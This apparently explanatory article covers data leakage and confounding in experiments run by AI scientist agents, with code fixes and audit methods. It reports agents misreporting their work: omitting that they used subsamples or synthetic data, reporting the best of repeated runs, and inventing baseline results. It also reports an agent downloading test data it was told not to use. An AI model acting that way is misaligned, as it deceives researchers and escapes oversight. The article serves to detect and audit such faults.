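# Detecting data leakage and confounded designs in automated experiments

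## What leakage, contamination and confounding are

Data leakage, contamination and confounding are faults that let an experiment produce a good result for the wrong reason. Statisticians knew about them long before research was automated, but they matter more now because software built on language models can plan and run experiments by itself, faster than people can read the results. A machine learning experiment usually ends in a single number, such as the share of cases a model gets right. People use that number to support a claim, such as that a program can diagnose a disease from a scan or that a new training method beats an old one. These faults raise the number, but the code still runs without errors and the results tables look normal.

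### Scoring a model on unseen data

A model is a rule that a computer fits to examples. Each example consists of some measurements, called predictors or features, and a label, which is the answer the model should give. The model's error rate on these same examples is a poor measure of how well it will label new ones. For instance, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar stored example. When it is tested on one of its stored examples, it finds that example and copies the label, so its error is zero even if someone assigned the labels by flipping a coin. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, a paper on gene-expression data, warns that for small samples in general, an error rate measured on the training samples is falsely low, and usually zero.

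Researchers therefore divide their data into three parts. They fit the model on a training set, choose between versions of it on a validation set, and measure the chosen version once on a test set. The test set is needed because the lowest validation error among, say, twenty versions is partly due to luck, so reporting that error would be a bit optimistic, as course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology point out.

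When data are scarce, many researchers use cross-validation instead of a single split. They divide the data into equal parts called folds, commonly five or ten, fit the model on all folds but one, and measure its error on the fold they left out. They repeat this until they have left out each fold once, then average the errors. Each sample's prediction thus comes from a model that did not train on it. With 50 samples and five folds, each model trains on only 40, so the estimated error may be somewhat too high, whereas leakage makes it too low.

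### The four flaws

**Data leakage** occurs when information that would be unavailable in real use reaches a model's training, tuning or selection and inflates its measured score. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a model for predicting high blood pressure whose features included whether the patient took drugs for it. A doctor who already knows about the prescription does not need the prediction. The paper sorts leakage into eight types, the crudest of which is having no separate test set.

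Test items that also appear in the training data can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a share *d* of the test items are duplicates of this kind, and the model recalls them perfectly. If its error rate on new items is *e*, its measured error rate will be (1 − *d*) × *e*. A classifier that is wrong on half of new items, no better than a coin flip, will have a measured error rate of only 20% if 60% of the test items are duplicates.

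**Contamination** is leakage in which test items or their answers were in a model's pretraining data, or in which the model retrieved them during the run. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large amount of text, much of it from the web. If that text included a forum thread with worked answers to a mathematics exam, the model's score on the exam measures memory as well as mathematical ability, in unknown proportions. An agent with a search tool can also find the same thread during the experiment. In practice, contamination differs from other leakage because it may have happened months earlier at another company, and splitting the local files carefully can't prevent that.

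A **confound** is a factor that varies together with the cause under study and could produce the observed effect on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan mention models for detecting pneumonia that were trained on one hospital's images and did not generalise to another's, because the two hospitals produce images in subtly different ways. Suppose a researcher pools scans from both hospitals, and one of them treats most of the pneumonia cases. A model can then score well by identifying the scanner, even on a random test set, because the test set comes from the same pool and contains the same pattern. The score is therefore not evidence that the model can detect pneumonia, although strictly speaking nothing has leaked, since the scanner's signature will also be in the images in real use.

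Confounds also occur in comparisons between methods. If an agent tries fifty settings for its new method and runs the old one only once, with default settings, the extra tuning could account for the whole gain.

**Distribution mismatch** is a difference between the data a model was tested on and the cases its claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a study that predicted autism after excluding borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose and which a clinic can't exclude. They classify this as leakage because, like other leakage, it involves a spurious correlation between features and outcome and makes the score too high. The two are arguably worth separating because the remedies differ. An auditor fixes leakage by finding and removing the route by which information leaked. With a mismatch there may be no such route, and the researcher has to collect other test data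 or make a narrower claim.

These categories can overlap. The pooled pneumonia scans contain a confound regardless of what anyone claims from them, and they are also a case of mismatch if someone claims the model will work in a third hospital.

### A worked example with random labels

A standard textbook simulation shows how large the effect of leakage can be. Take 50 samples in two classes of equal size, and give each sample 5,000 measurements from a random number generator. The measurements have nothing to do with the classes, so any classifier will be wrong half the time on new samples. Then follow a recipe that looks quite sensible:

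1. Using all 50 samples, compute how strongly each predictor correlates with the class label, and keep the 100 with the highest correlation.
2. Build a nearest-neighbour classifier on those 100 predictors.
3. Estimate its error by cross-validation.

Over 50 repetitions of the simulation, the cross-validation error averaged 3%. The true error is 50%.

The problem is in step 1. With 50 samples, the correlation between a label and an unrelated predictor is zero on average, but it has a standard deviation of 1/√49, or about 0.14. Among 5,000 such predictors, the top hundred will all have correlations of roughly 0.3 or above by chance. Each one predicts the class only weakly, but together they predict it very well in these 50 samples and no better than chance in any others.

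Cross-validation in step 3 can't expose this, because the samples it holds out have already helped to choose the predictors. In the simulation, the chosen predictors had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the label in a random group of ten samples, which is about the number that five-fold cross-validation would hold out. The correlation should have been about zero.

To fix this, the researcher sets each fold aside before selecting predictors, picks the 100 best predictors and fits the classifier using only the remaining samples, and then predicts the held-out labels. The correlations in the held-out fold now average about zero, and the measured error returns to around 50%. *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of Stanford University course notes, reports a similar result from a less extreme set-up, with 200 people, 1,000 random "genes", and logistic regression (a simple and very common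 statistical model) on the 20 genes that looked most significant. The error was 3% when the genes were chosen using all the data and close to 50% when they were chosen inside each fold. In code, the only difference may be whether the selection step comes before the loop over the folds or inside it.

The predictors gained an unfair advantage because the researcher used the class labels to choose them. They would have gained none if the researcher had first kept only the 1,000 predictors with the highest variance, without looking at the labels.

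Cross-validation can still estimate error correctly on average when predictors vastly outnumber samples, provided the whole procedure is repeated in each fold. A second simulation tested this with 20 samples, 500 random predictors and a classifier that applies a single cut-off to a single predictor. When the predictor and cut-off were chosen afresh in each fold, the error over 50 simulated datasets averaged about 50%, the correct rate for random predictors. A predictor that does well on 16 samples by chance has no advantage on the other four. The individual estimates varied considerably around that average, however, so an impressive score on a very small dataset can be due to luck even when there is no leakage.

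### How common leakage is in published research

Leakage is quite common, at least in the fields where people have looked for it. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that Kapoor and Narayanan compile, had reached 41 papers from 30 fields by May 2024. Each of the 41 reports leakage in its own field, and together they cover 648 affected papers. Earlier totals were smaller, with 329 affected papers in Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) and 294 in their 2023 article. The total can also go down, because the compilers revise old entries. One review of radiology papers accounts for 62 affected papers in the 2022 edition and 16 in the 2024 list.

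A count of faulty papers is hard to interpret without the number of papers checked, which 20 of the 41 entries on the Princeton University list give. Together, those 20 entries cover 1,014 papers, of which 560 (55%) had a fault. A single review of studies that predict court decisions accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the share is 48%. The share varies widely between fields. A review of software engineering found faults in 11 of 58 papers, and one of satellite imaging found them in 17 of 17.

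"About half" seems a fair description of the error rate in the literatures that somebody has examined, but nobody knows the rate in the rest of machine learning in science. People tend to write such reviews when they already suspect a problem, and a review that found no errors would not be on the list, which biases the figure upward. It is also biased downward, because most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code, which may contain further errors. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound partly for this reason.

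The errors can also be large enough to overturn a conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers on predicting civil war and found leakage in four. Those four were the only ones claiming that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

Scientists usually have the entire dataset on hand while building a model, and Kapoor and Narayanan see this as a frequent cause of leakage. An AI agent that starts work in a folder containing all the data is in the same position. In a modelling competition, a third party instead keeps the test data from the contestants until the end.

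### Where the flaws enter an AI scientist system

An AI scientist system is software built on language models that plans experiments, writes and runs their code, and writes up the results. Two decades ago, a "Robot Scientist" was forming and testing hypotheses about yeast genes, but earlier systems like it mostly searched a narrow space with a built-in check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reserves the term "autonomous research agent" for a system in which the language model, rather than a person, picks the next action within at least one stage of research. Some of these systems handle a single stage. Others go from idea to manuscript, including literature review, experiments and analysis, and some add an automated review at the end.

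Suppose somebody gives such a system a public dataset of patient records from one hospital group and asks for a better way to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days.

An automated experiment begins with an idea, perhaps that adding the doctors' notes will improve the prediction. If the dataset is well known, the language model may have been pretrained on dozens of papers about it, including reports of which methods scored best on its test portion. The idea is then not independent of the test set, even before any code has run. There can also be a mismatch between the hypothesis and the data, for example if the hypothesis is about patients in general but the records come from one group of hospitals. During the literature review, the agent searches the web and code repositories and may find a copy of the data that includes the test answers, which is contamination during the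 run.

An agent can introduce these problems in more ways at the design stage than at any other. It chooses which columns to use, and one of them might be a billing code that the hospital enters only after a second admission. It chooses how to split the data, and a random split by hospital stay will put some patients in both the training and test sets. It also chooses a baseline. If the version with notes runs on a large model and the version without them runs on a small one, model size is a confound.

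Then the agent writes the code and runs it. The mistake from the random-label example happens at this stage, as does filling in missing values from the full dataset before splitting it. Agents also repeatedly run the code, look at the score, change something and run it again. If the score comes from the test set, the agent is using the test set to choose between versions, which it should do with the validation set. Human researchers do this too, but they tend to stop after fewer rounds.

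In the analysis, the agent decides which runs count. It may drop patients with incomplete records, who may well be sicker, and so test on an easier population than the one in the claim. It may also credit the doctors' notes with a gain when the same version also introduced a longer training run. The manuscript then presents the winning configuration. Ding and colleagues warn that its claim may rest on a weak baseline, or on a result the system selected afterwards from many attempts, and that readers may not notice either problem. The manuscript may also broaden the claim to "patients" when the data covered only one hospital group's patients.

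If the system has a review stage, a language model typically reads the manuscript and comments on it. A reviewer that sees only the manuscript cannot detect that the selection step ran before the loop. If its comments lead the agent to try for a stronger result on the same test set, the review adds another round of selection.

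## Collecting the records an audit needs

Most of the faults in the readmission example can't be seen in the manuscript but can be found in the code, data and logs. Before starting, an auditor should ask for six records: the exact claim, the code at a fixed version, the data with file hashes, the split files, the agent's trace, and a list of every run, including abandoned ones. The auditor should ask early, because an agent may work in a temporary folder that disappears when the job ends. Some repositories that agents leave behind are too incomplete to audit.

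### What each record reveals

The claim should be one sentence with a number in it. For the readmission system, the claim might be that adding the doctors' notes raises the share of readmissions the model catches from 60% to 66%, at the same rate of false alarms, among this hospital group's patients. From that sentence, the auditor can tell which two versions to compare, on which measure, and which patients the test data must represent. If the manuscript says only that "notes substantially improve prediction", the auditor should first get somebody to write the claim in this detail.

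Auditors also benefit from knowing which output file each number came from. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which research agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Without such a link, an auditor checking a reported 66% has to search the folder for a file containing that number, and there may be several.

An auditor needs the code to find mistakes like the one in the random-label example, and it has to be the version that produced the reported number. An agent may rewrite its script dozens of times in a day, so the script in the folder at the end may not be that version. Version-control programs such as Git store each saved state of the code under its own identifier, so an author can name the exact state that produced a result. The auditor also needs the version numbers of the software libraries.

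A written description of the method is a poor substitute for a record of the steps actually run. *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a test in which AI agents tried to repeat published astronomy analyses. For one paper, the researchers ran 12 plausible versions of the analysis on the same data and got distances from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). Only one version matched the published figure of about 2.70. The paper included the correction that produced the match, but the agents hadn't recognised that it mattered. Of 13 other papers, all from *Nature*, 11 were too ambiguous for the agents to settle on a single sequence of steps.

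A file hash is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. Changing one digit in the file changes the string. If the hash from the run matches the hash of the dataset in the claim, the agent loaded the right file. Agents sometimes use other data. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, a dataset and a script for loading it. In 2 of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs and 5 of The AI Scientist v2's 20, the system worked on a subsample or on synthetic data it had generated. Neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers mentioned this, nor did some of The AI Scientist v2's. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, also found that The AI Scientist v2 often built its methods on synthetic data, although they had supplied the real files.

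A matching hash doesn't rule out subsampling, since a script can load the correct file and then drop nine rows in ten. To check for subsampling, the auditor needs the split files, which list the identifier of every row in the training, validation and test sets, with one list per fold if the agent used cross-validation. With these files and a few lines of code, the auditor can also check whether any patient is in both the training and test sets. The random seed (the number that starts the shuffle) is a weaker record on its own, because the same seed can produce a different split if the rows are in another order or the library has changed.

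The trace covers what happened between the saved files, such as a web search or a download. Queen and colleagues ran their AI scientist system, also called DiscoveryAgent, on a protein benchmark, ProteinGym, and it downloaded the test data despite being told not to. An "audit agent", a second agent that searches the records of the first, followed some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round of work in which it happened. The researchers needed the trace to know which rounds they could keep. They restored the state saved at the end of round 5, tightened the restrictions on file and web access, and ran the work again from round 6.

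The list of runs should give each run's settings, its score, and the part of the data that produced the score. If the reported result is the best of 50, the auditor needs to know about the other 49. Records of these unreported runs are the most likely to be missing. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* quotes Nihar Shah, one of the three researchers who tested the two open-source systems, saying that the agents' misconduct took "a lot of sleuthing to track down". The misconduct included running an experiment several times and reporting only the best outcome. Some newer systems are designed to record their failures. *AutoScientists* (2026), for example, stores failed hypotheses in "dead-end registries".

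An auditor who suspects that the list of runs is incomplete can compare it with records outside the agent's control, such as the computing cluster's job log or the bill for language model calls. If those records show 300 hours of computing and the listed runs add up to 40, some runs are probably missing.

### How much a reader can tell from the paper

Collecting these records is tedious, but reading a paper carefully can't always replace them. In a 2022 paper from Princeton University, Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that nobody could have caught any of the errors in the civil-war studies by reading the papers.

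Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect four flaws in research projects that the two open-source systems had produced. The flaws were data leakage, choosing benchmarks that favor the method, misusing performance measures, and post-hoc selection, which means trying several candidates on the test set and reporting the one that did best. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without. A classifier built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each project had the flaw, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, the trace and the code.

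| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with trace and code | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47.0% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30.0% |

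With only the paper, the classifier did no better than chance overall. On leakage, it flagged 47 of the 100 leaky projects and 56 of the 100 sound ones. That is 91 correct answers out of 200, which is within the range that guessing would often produce. With the trace and code, it flagged 83 of the leaky projects and 22 of the sound ones.

The size of the improvement should be interpreted with some caution because many of the flaws were inserted by hand. Luo and colleagues did this because the two systems seldom or never produced leakage or metric misuse on their own in these projects. For leakage, the researchers changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the trace to match. They describe no corresponding change to the papers. If the papers were unchanged, a score near 50% from the paper alone was almost guaranteed, since the flawed and sound papers would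 not have differed in any relevant way.

The inserted leak was also one of the crudest kinds, and the edited trace contained a truthful account of it. A subtler leak, such as filling in missing values before splitting the data, might well be harder to find. The hand-inserted flaws may therefore have made the records look more useful than they are. The gain in accuracy was 34.5 points for leakage and 24.5 for metric misuse, but only about 15 to 17 points for the other two flaws, which Luo and colleagues do not list among those they had to insert.

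The experiment compared the paper alone with the paper plus all the other records, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the code and how much from the trace. For post-hoc selection, the records more than doubled recall but didn't reduce the false alarm rate, which went from 25% to 27%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a fast model from the spring of 2025, and a current one would probably make better use of the code and logs. It would not do much better with the paper alone if the relevant facts aren't in it. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code with any paper that an AI scientist system produces. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called their core findings "worth taking seriously", according to NDTV.

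### What happened to agents' scores when reviewers saw the files

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, studied flaws that agents had produced on their own. Three coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code) each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer, scored every manuscript from 0 to 10. Then the three agents reviewed all the papers, this time with read-only access to the code, logs and results.

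| Agent | Manuscript only | With the files | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | −0.85 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | −0.42 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | −0.86 |

For comparison, the Stanford reviewer gave an average score of 5.59 to a sample of papers accepted by the machine learning conference ICLR and 5.34 to a sample of rejected ones. Judged on the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers looked about as good as the average human submission. When the review also covered the files, Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared.

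The files may not explain the whole drop. The two sets of scores came from different reviewers with different instructions, and the second group may have been harsher. Separating the two effects would require the same agents to review the manuscripts without the files as well, and Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

Their manual inspection is stronger evidence. Two of the researchers went through each paper together and compared it with the files. They looked for reported numbers that differed from the saved results, and for components or settings that differed from the code. They found such mismatches in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Some of Kimi Code's papers included results for baselines that it had never run. These results look like any other row in a table, so the only way to detect them is to look for a record of the run.

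The inspection is also a reason to ask for the agent's original plan along with the claim. In 24% of the papers, the experiments departed from the plan or from the manuscript. For example, an agent might plan a baseline but never code it, and a reader of the finished paper would not know that the comparison was missing.

The manuscript-only scores could even rank topics in the wrong order. Codex and Kimi Code got higher scores from the Stanford reviewer on topics that needed graphics processors, such as computer vision, than on topics that needed only ordinary processors. When reviewers had the files, every agent scored lower on the graphics-processor topics, although for Codex the difference was tiny. Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because papers in these popular fields are easier to make presentable, while the experiments are harder to run correctly.

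### Why the records have to be organised

An auditor with a complete set of files may still fail to find the relevant one. Queen and colleagues tested this using research on variable stars, whose brightness changes over time. Three systems had built programs to classify such stars: DiscoveryAgent, another AI scientist system called Kosmos, and a general-purpose coding agent that was repeatedly prompted to continue. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them to make the research look better. Some alterations improved a number or enlarged a sample. Others removed a caveat or described a validation step that never happened. They did this five times per system, altering a different set of 25 claims each time.

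An auditor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, using the files that the system had left. Only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. The researchers scored the auditor by its F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is 1 if the auditor flags every altered claim and nothing else, and low if either precision or recall is low. An auditor that finds 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flags one sound claim has a precision and a recall of 0.96, so its F1 is also 0.96. An auditor that flags all 50 claims has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67.

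With DiscoveryAgent's records, the auditor's average F1 was 0.965. With only the altered report, it was 0.268. An auditor that found about four of the 25 misrepresented cases and raised no false alarms would score about the same. Flagging everything would have scored 0.67, so the auditor probably seldom chose "misrepresented" when it had nothing to compare a claim with.

The auditor did less well with the other two systems' files, and the gap widened when the researchers replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with its sibling models Terra and Luna. Some of the misses show why:

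- Kosmos's altered report gave the coverage of one colour band as 58.7% when it was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the obvious summary file merely pointed to another file with the true value.
- Kosmos's altered report also lowered the rate at which the classifier confused two rare classes from 43% to 34%. Five of nine auditors caught this. The correct value was in the output of a notebook and not in the main results table.
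- The coding agent's report had originally included a warning that it had used the same validation set both to choose the model and to evaluate it at the end. The altered version left the warning out, and all three auditors missed the omission. The evidence was still in the files, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

The missing warning is the most worrying of these for anyone looking for leakage, because no single file in the coding agent's folder revealed the reuse. An auditor would have had to notice which data one experiment used for selection, then find the final evaluation elsewhere and see that it used the same data.

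DiscoveryAgent's records make this sort of connection easier. Each time its directing agent queries another agent, the system saves a file with the agents' conversations, intermediate results and settings, plus a human-readable version. It also keeps the code, data and figures in Git and labels each saved state with the round and query that produced it. An auditor can therefore pick any step and see the information the agents had and the files on disk at that point.

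Queen and colleagues were testing their own system, so somebody else should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the ranking of the three systems. The systems also had different reports, and their altered claims may not have been equally hard to spot. To check this, the researchers had language models rate how hard each alteration was to spot, without telling them which system it came from. Among alterations with similar ratings, the auditor still found more with DiscoveryAgent's records. The comparison between 0.965 and 0.268 is less open to this objection, because the auditor and the altered claims were the same in both conditions. A small study with human reviewers pointed in the same direction.

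A high F1 here means that the auditor can tell whether a report matches the records, but not necessarily whether the experiment was sound. If an agent trains on the test set, logs that it did so and reports its score accurately, the auditor would correctly label the score "supported". It would find the leak only if asked to check how the agent had used the data.

### Forms that authors fill in

Authors can answer standard questions about their files instead of handing them all over. In 2022, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed one such form, the model info sheet, which requires authors to argue that their model is free of leakage by explaining how they kept the training and test data apart, why each feature would legitimately be available to the model, and why the test set represents the cases their claim covers. A group of 19 researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, later published the broader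 REFORMS checklist, whose 32 questions also cover topics such as the study's goal, data quality, and uncertainty in the results.

A specific question can prompt researchers to check something they would otherwise have overlooked. A researcher who has to write down whether feature selection came before or after the split may go back to the code and discover a mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that model info sheets would have made the leakage detectable in all the faulty civil-war papers. But they already knew where the errors were, and the original authors might not have given answers that revealed them.

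The main limit of these forms is that they depend on truthful and competent answers. The researcher in the random-label example could sincerely but wrongly report that cross-validation kept the training and test data apart, since anyone who understood the mistake would probably not have made it. A dishonest author can give the same answer, and a reader without the code can't tell either of them from a researcher who did the work properly.

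Both problems are likely to be worse with AI agents. A language model can write 32 fluent answers in seconds, whether or not they are true. An agent like Kimi Code, which contradicted its own files in most of its papers, is unlikely to fill in the form accurately. An auditor can still use the answers as a list of things to check, since most of them correspond to one of the six records. If the agent claims on the form that it used the test set once, the auditor can check the list of runs. If it claims that no patient is in both sets, the auditor can use the split files to confirm or refute this.

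In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) argues that researchers should keep a short record while they work. Journals currently ask them to disclose that they used AI, but not which choices it shaped. A record made at the time of a decision is harder to adjust once the results are in, although a person can still leave things out. For an agent, the surrounding software can write the log automatically and store it where the agent cannot edit it, so the record depends much less on the agent's own account.

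## Tracing the data from source to test score

An auditor who has the records can look for leakage by starting at the reported score and working back through the pipeline to the raw data. At every step except the final scoring, the auditor checks whether the computation used any test rows or any fact from after the moment of prediction. If it did, the score may be too high.

Working backward from the reported number is usually quicker than reading the code from the top, because an agent's folder may contain dozens of scripts that weren't used to produce it.

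### Working back from the number

The auditor starts at the line of code that computed the test score. In Python, this is usually a call to a scoring function, such as `roc_auc_score(y_test, predictions)`, which takes the true labels and the model's predictions. The auditor finds the line that last changed each of these inputs, then the inputs to that line, and so on back to the files the script read. If another script wrote one of those files, the auditor traces that script the same way, until reaching the data as the hospital, laboratory or survey first recorded them.

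Steps that combine rows, such as taking an average or fitting a model, need examining because they can carry information from test rows to training rows. In Python, they often contain `fit`, `fit_transform`, `groupby` or `fillna`. A step that treats each row by itself, such as converting pounds to kilograms, can't leak information this way, so it can safely come before the split.

For the readmission system, the trail behind the 66% in its claim might look like this:

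| Step, last one first | Rows used | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the share of readmissions the model catches | Test | Sound; the only step that should use test rows |
| Choose the cut-off for raising an alarm | Validation | Sound |
| Fit the model | Training | Sound |
| Keep the 200 words in the notes most associated with readmission | All | Leak: the choice used test labels |
| Split the hospital stays at random | All | Leak: some patients are in both sets |
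| Add billing codes to each stay | All | Leak: staff enter one code only after a second admission |

An auditor who stopped after the first three steps would have found nothing wrong.

To measure how much a leak inflated a score, the auditor corrects only the leaking step and reruns the code. The difference between the two scores is the inflation, plus or minus some noise. A common score for this purpose is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) changed only the random seed of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and found that its AUC typically varied by about 0.003. A difference smaller than that is weak evidence that the leak affected the score.

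### The eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage are a useful list of what to look for when tracing the data. This table shows how many of the 41 reviews on the Princeton University list report each type. Many reviews report more than one.

| Group | Type | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Test set not separate from training | No test set | 14 |
| | Preprocessing both sets together | 10 |
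| | Selecting features on both sets together | 9 |
| | Duplicates across the split | 4 |
| Illegitimate features | Features the model should not have | 7 |
| Test set does not match the claim | Temporal leakage | 4 |
| | Dependence between training and test items | 11 |
| | Biased test sample | 6 |

A missing test set may top the list partly because most of the reviewers read only the paper, where this type is the easiest to notice. Checking for the last type, a biased test sample, mostly means finding out where the data came from. An auditor can look for the other seven types in the code and data.

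### No test set

In the simplest case, the code calls `model.fit(X, y)` and then `model.score(X, y)`, so it scores the model on the rows it trained on. In a less obvious case, the agent splits the data correctly but later refits the model on all of it, perhaps to save a final version, and then scores the refitted model on the test rows. The scoring line looks normal because the test rows are still named `X_test`.

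The auditor should find the last `fit` call before the score and compare its row identifiers with those in the test set. If any identifier appears in both, the agent has to refit the model on the training rows alone and redo any tuning that used the full data.

### Preprocessing both sets together

Preprocessing turns raw values into inputs a model can use. Common steps are filling in missing values (imputation), putting columns on the same scale, and replacing categories with numbers. Many of these steps use a statistic calculated from the data, such as a column's median. If the code calculates that statistic from all the rows, the test rows influence the training data.

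This fragment makes that mistake in its first line. Its second line makes the feature-selection mistake from the random-label example.

```python
# Faulty
X = SimpleImputer(strategy="median").fit_transform(X)   # medians of all rows
X = SelectKBest(k=20).fit_transform(X, y)               # uses all labels
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y, random_state=0)
model = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train)
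auc = roc_auc_score(y_test, model.predict_proba(X_test)[:, 1])
```

```python
# Corrected
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y, random_state=0)
model = make_pipeline(SimpleImputer(strategy="median"),
                      SelectKBest(k=20),
                      LogisticRegression())
model.fit(X_train, y_train)                             # training rows only
auc = roc_auc_score(y_test, model.predict_proba(X_test)[:, 1])
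```

The corrected version splits the data first. It then uses `make_pipeline`, a function from the Python library scikit-learn, to combine the other steps into one object. When the code calls `fit`, that object uses the training rows to calculate the medians and pick the 20 columns. It later applies the same medians and columns to the test rows. The agent should pass the whole object to the cross-validation function so that every step runs again in each fold.

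A quick check is to print the number of rows that each `fit` or `fit_transform` call receives. If the dataset has 1,000 rows and the training set has 750, a call that receives 1,000 rows used test rows.

Joint preprocessing is most dangerous when it uses the labels. Target encoding, for example, replaces each category with the average outcome of its rows. A ward with five patients, two of whom came back within 30 days, would get the value 0.4. If the code computes these averages before the split, a test patient's own outcome has a one-fifth weight in the value the model receives for that patient. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, tested this by adding a random categorical feature unrelated to the outcome. With about two rows per category, encoding before the split raised the AUC of a logistic regression by 5.9 points on average (a point is 0.01). With about 50 rows per category,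 it added 0.6 points, because each label had much less weight in its category's average.

### Selecting features on both sets together

Random data show the mechanism most clearly, but the effect can be just as striking in real data. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) used brain scans to predict young people's age, reasoning test scores and attention problems. They measured performance by the correlation between predicted and actual values. In one of their datasets, a correct analysis could not predict attention problems (a correlation of 0.01), but when they chose the features using all the participants, the correlation rose to 0.48. For age, which the scans already predicted well (0.80), the same mistake added only 0.03. This kind of leak can therefore inflate performance most when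 the data have no real predictive value.

In code, the auditor should look for `SelectKBest`, a correlation table, or a significance test that runs before the split or outside the cross-validation loop. An agent may also print the correlations for the full dataset early on and later write a fixed list such as `features = ["age", "prior_stays", "sodium"]`, which leaves no selection step in the final script. For any hand-written list of columns, the auditor should therefore search the trace for where it first appeared and check what the agent had just looked at.

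The fix is the same as in the random-label example. Moving a fixed list to another line of code doesn't remove the leakage if the list was made by looking at all the data.

### Duplicates across the split

Duplicates often enter when someone merges two sources that share records. They can also come from oversampling, which copies rows of a rare class so the model sees more of them. If the code oversamples before splitting the data, copies of the same row can end up on both sides of the split. Some agents use SMOTE, which creates new rows by interpolating between existing ones, but this is no safer. In 777 datasets with a rare class, Roth found that SMOTE inflated scores practically as much as plain copying did.

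The auditor can easily find exact copies by hashing each row's features and looking for hashes that occur in both the training and test sets. Near-copies, such as the same patient with a corrected birth date or the same photograph at another size, have different hashes. To find these, the auditor can round the numbers before hashing, or list the most similar training row for each test row and inspect the closest pairs. The agent should then remove duplicates before splitting the data, and oversample only the training rows.

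How much a duplicate raises the test score depends on the model. Sharma copied 20% of the test rows into the training set, which raised AUC by an average of 2.6 points for random forests but only 0.7 for logistic regression. A logistic regression has one coefficient per feature, so it can't easily memorise a single row. Dataset size matters too. In Roth's tests, oversampling inflated the AUC by 25 points with 50 rows and by 7 points with 2,000.

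### Illegitimate features

A feature is illegitimate if the model would not have it in real use, or if it is a stand-in for the label. The billing code in the readmission example meets both conditions. Illegitimate features usually enter through the line that builds the feature table. An agent might write `X = df.drop(columns=["readmitted"])`, which removes the label and keeps every other column, legitimate or not.

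Careful splitting doesn't help here, because the feature is just as informative in the test rows as in the training rows. The auditor has to find out what each column means and when it was recorded, which may require the dataset's documentation or a call to the hospital. Kapoor and Narayanan don't divide this type further because the judgement depends so much on the subject.

When a dataset has hundreds of columns, the auditor can decide which to check first by fitting a simple model on each one alone. If a single column reaches an AUC of 0.95 and the full model reaches 0.96, that column deserves a close look. Columns with values only for positive cases are also suspicious, because whether a value is missing reveals the label. The auditor can fix a leak by dropping the column or replacing it with an earlier value that would have been available at prediction time.

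### Temporal leakage

If the claim is about predicting the future, every training row should be older than every test row. A random split breaks this rule, and scikit-learn's `train_test_split` shuffles the rows by default. The model may then train on patients from 2025 and predict the outcomes of patients from 2023. Individual features can also contain information from the future. For instance, if a table is sorted by date, the command `bfill()` fills a gap with a value from a later date.

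The basic check is that the latest date in the training set comes before the earliest date in the test set. If outcomes take time to occur, there should also be a gap between the two dates. For example, nobody knows whether a patient has avoided readmission for 30 days until 30 days have passed, so the last training patient should have left hospital at least 30 days before the first prediction in the test period. To repair a random split, the agent picks a cut-off date, trains on the data from before it and tests on the data from after it. It can repeat this with several cut-off dates, which is called walk-forward evaluation.

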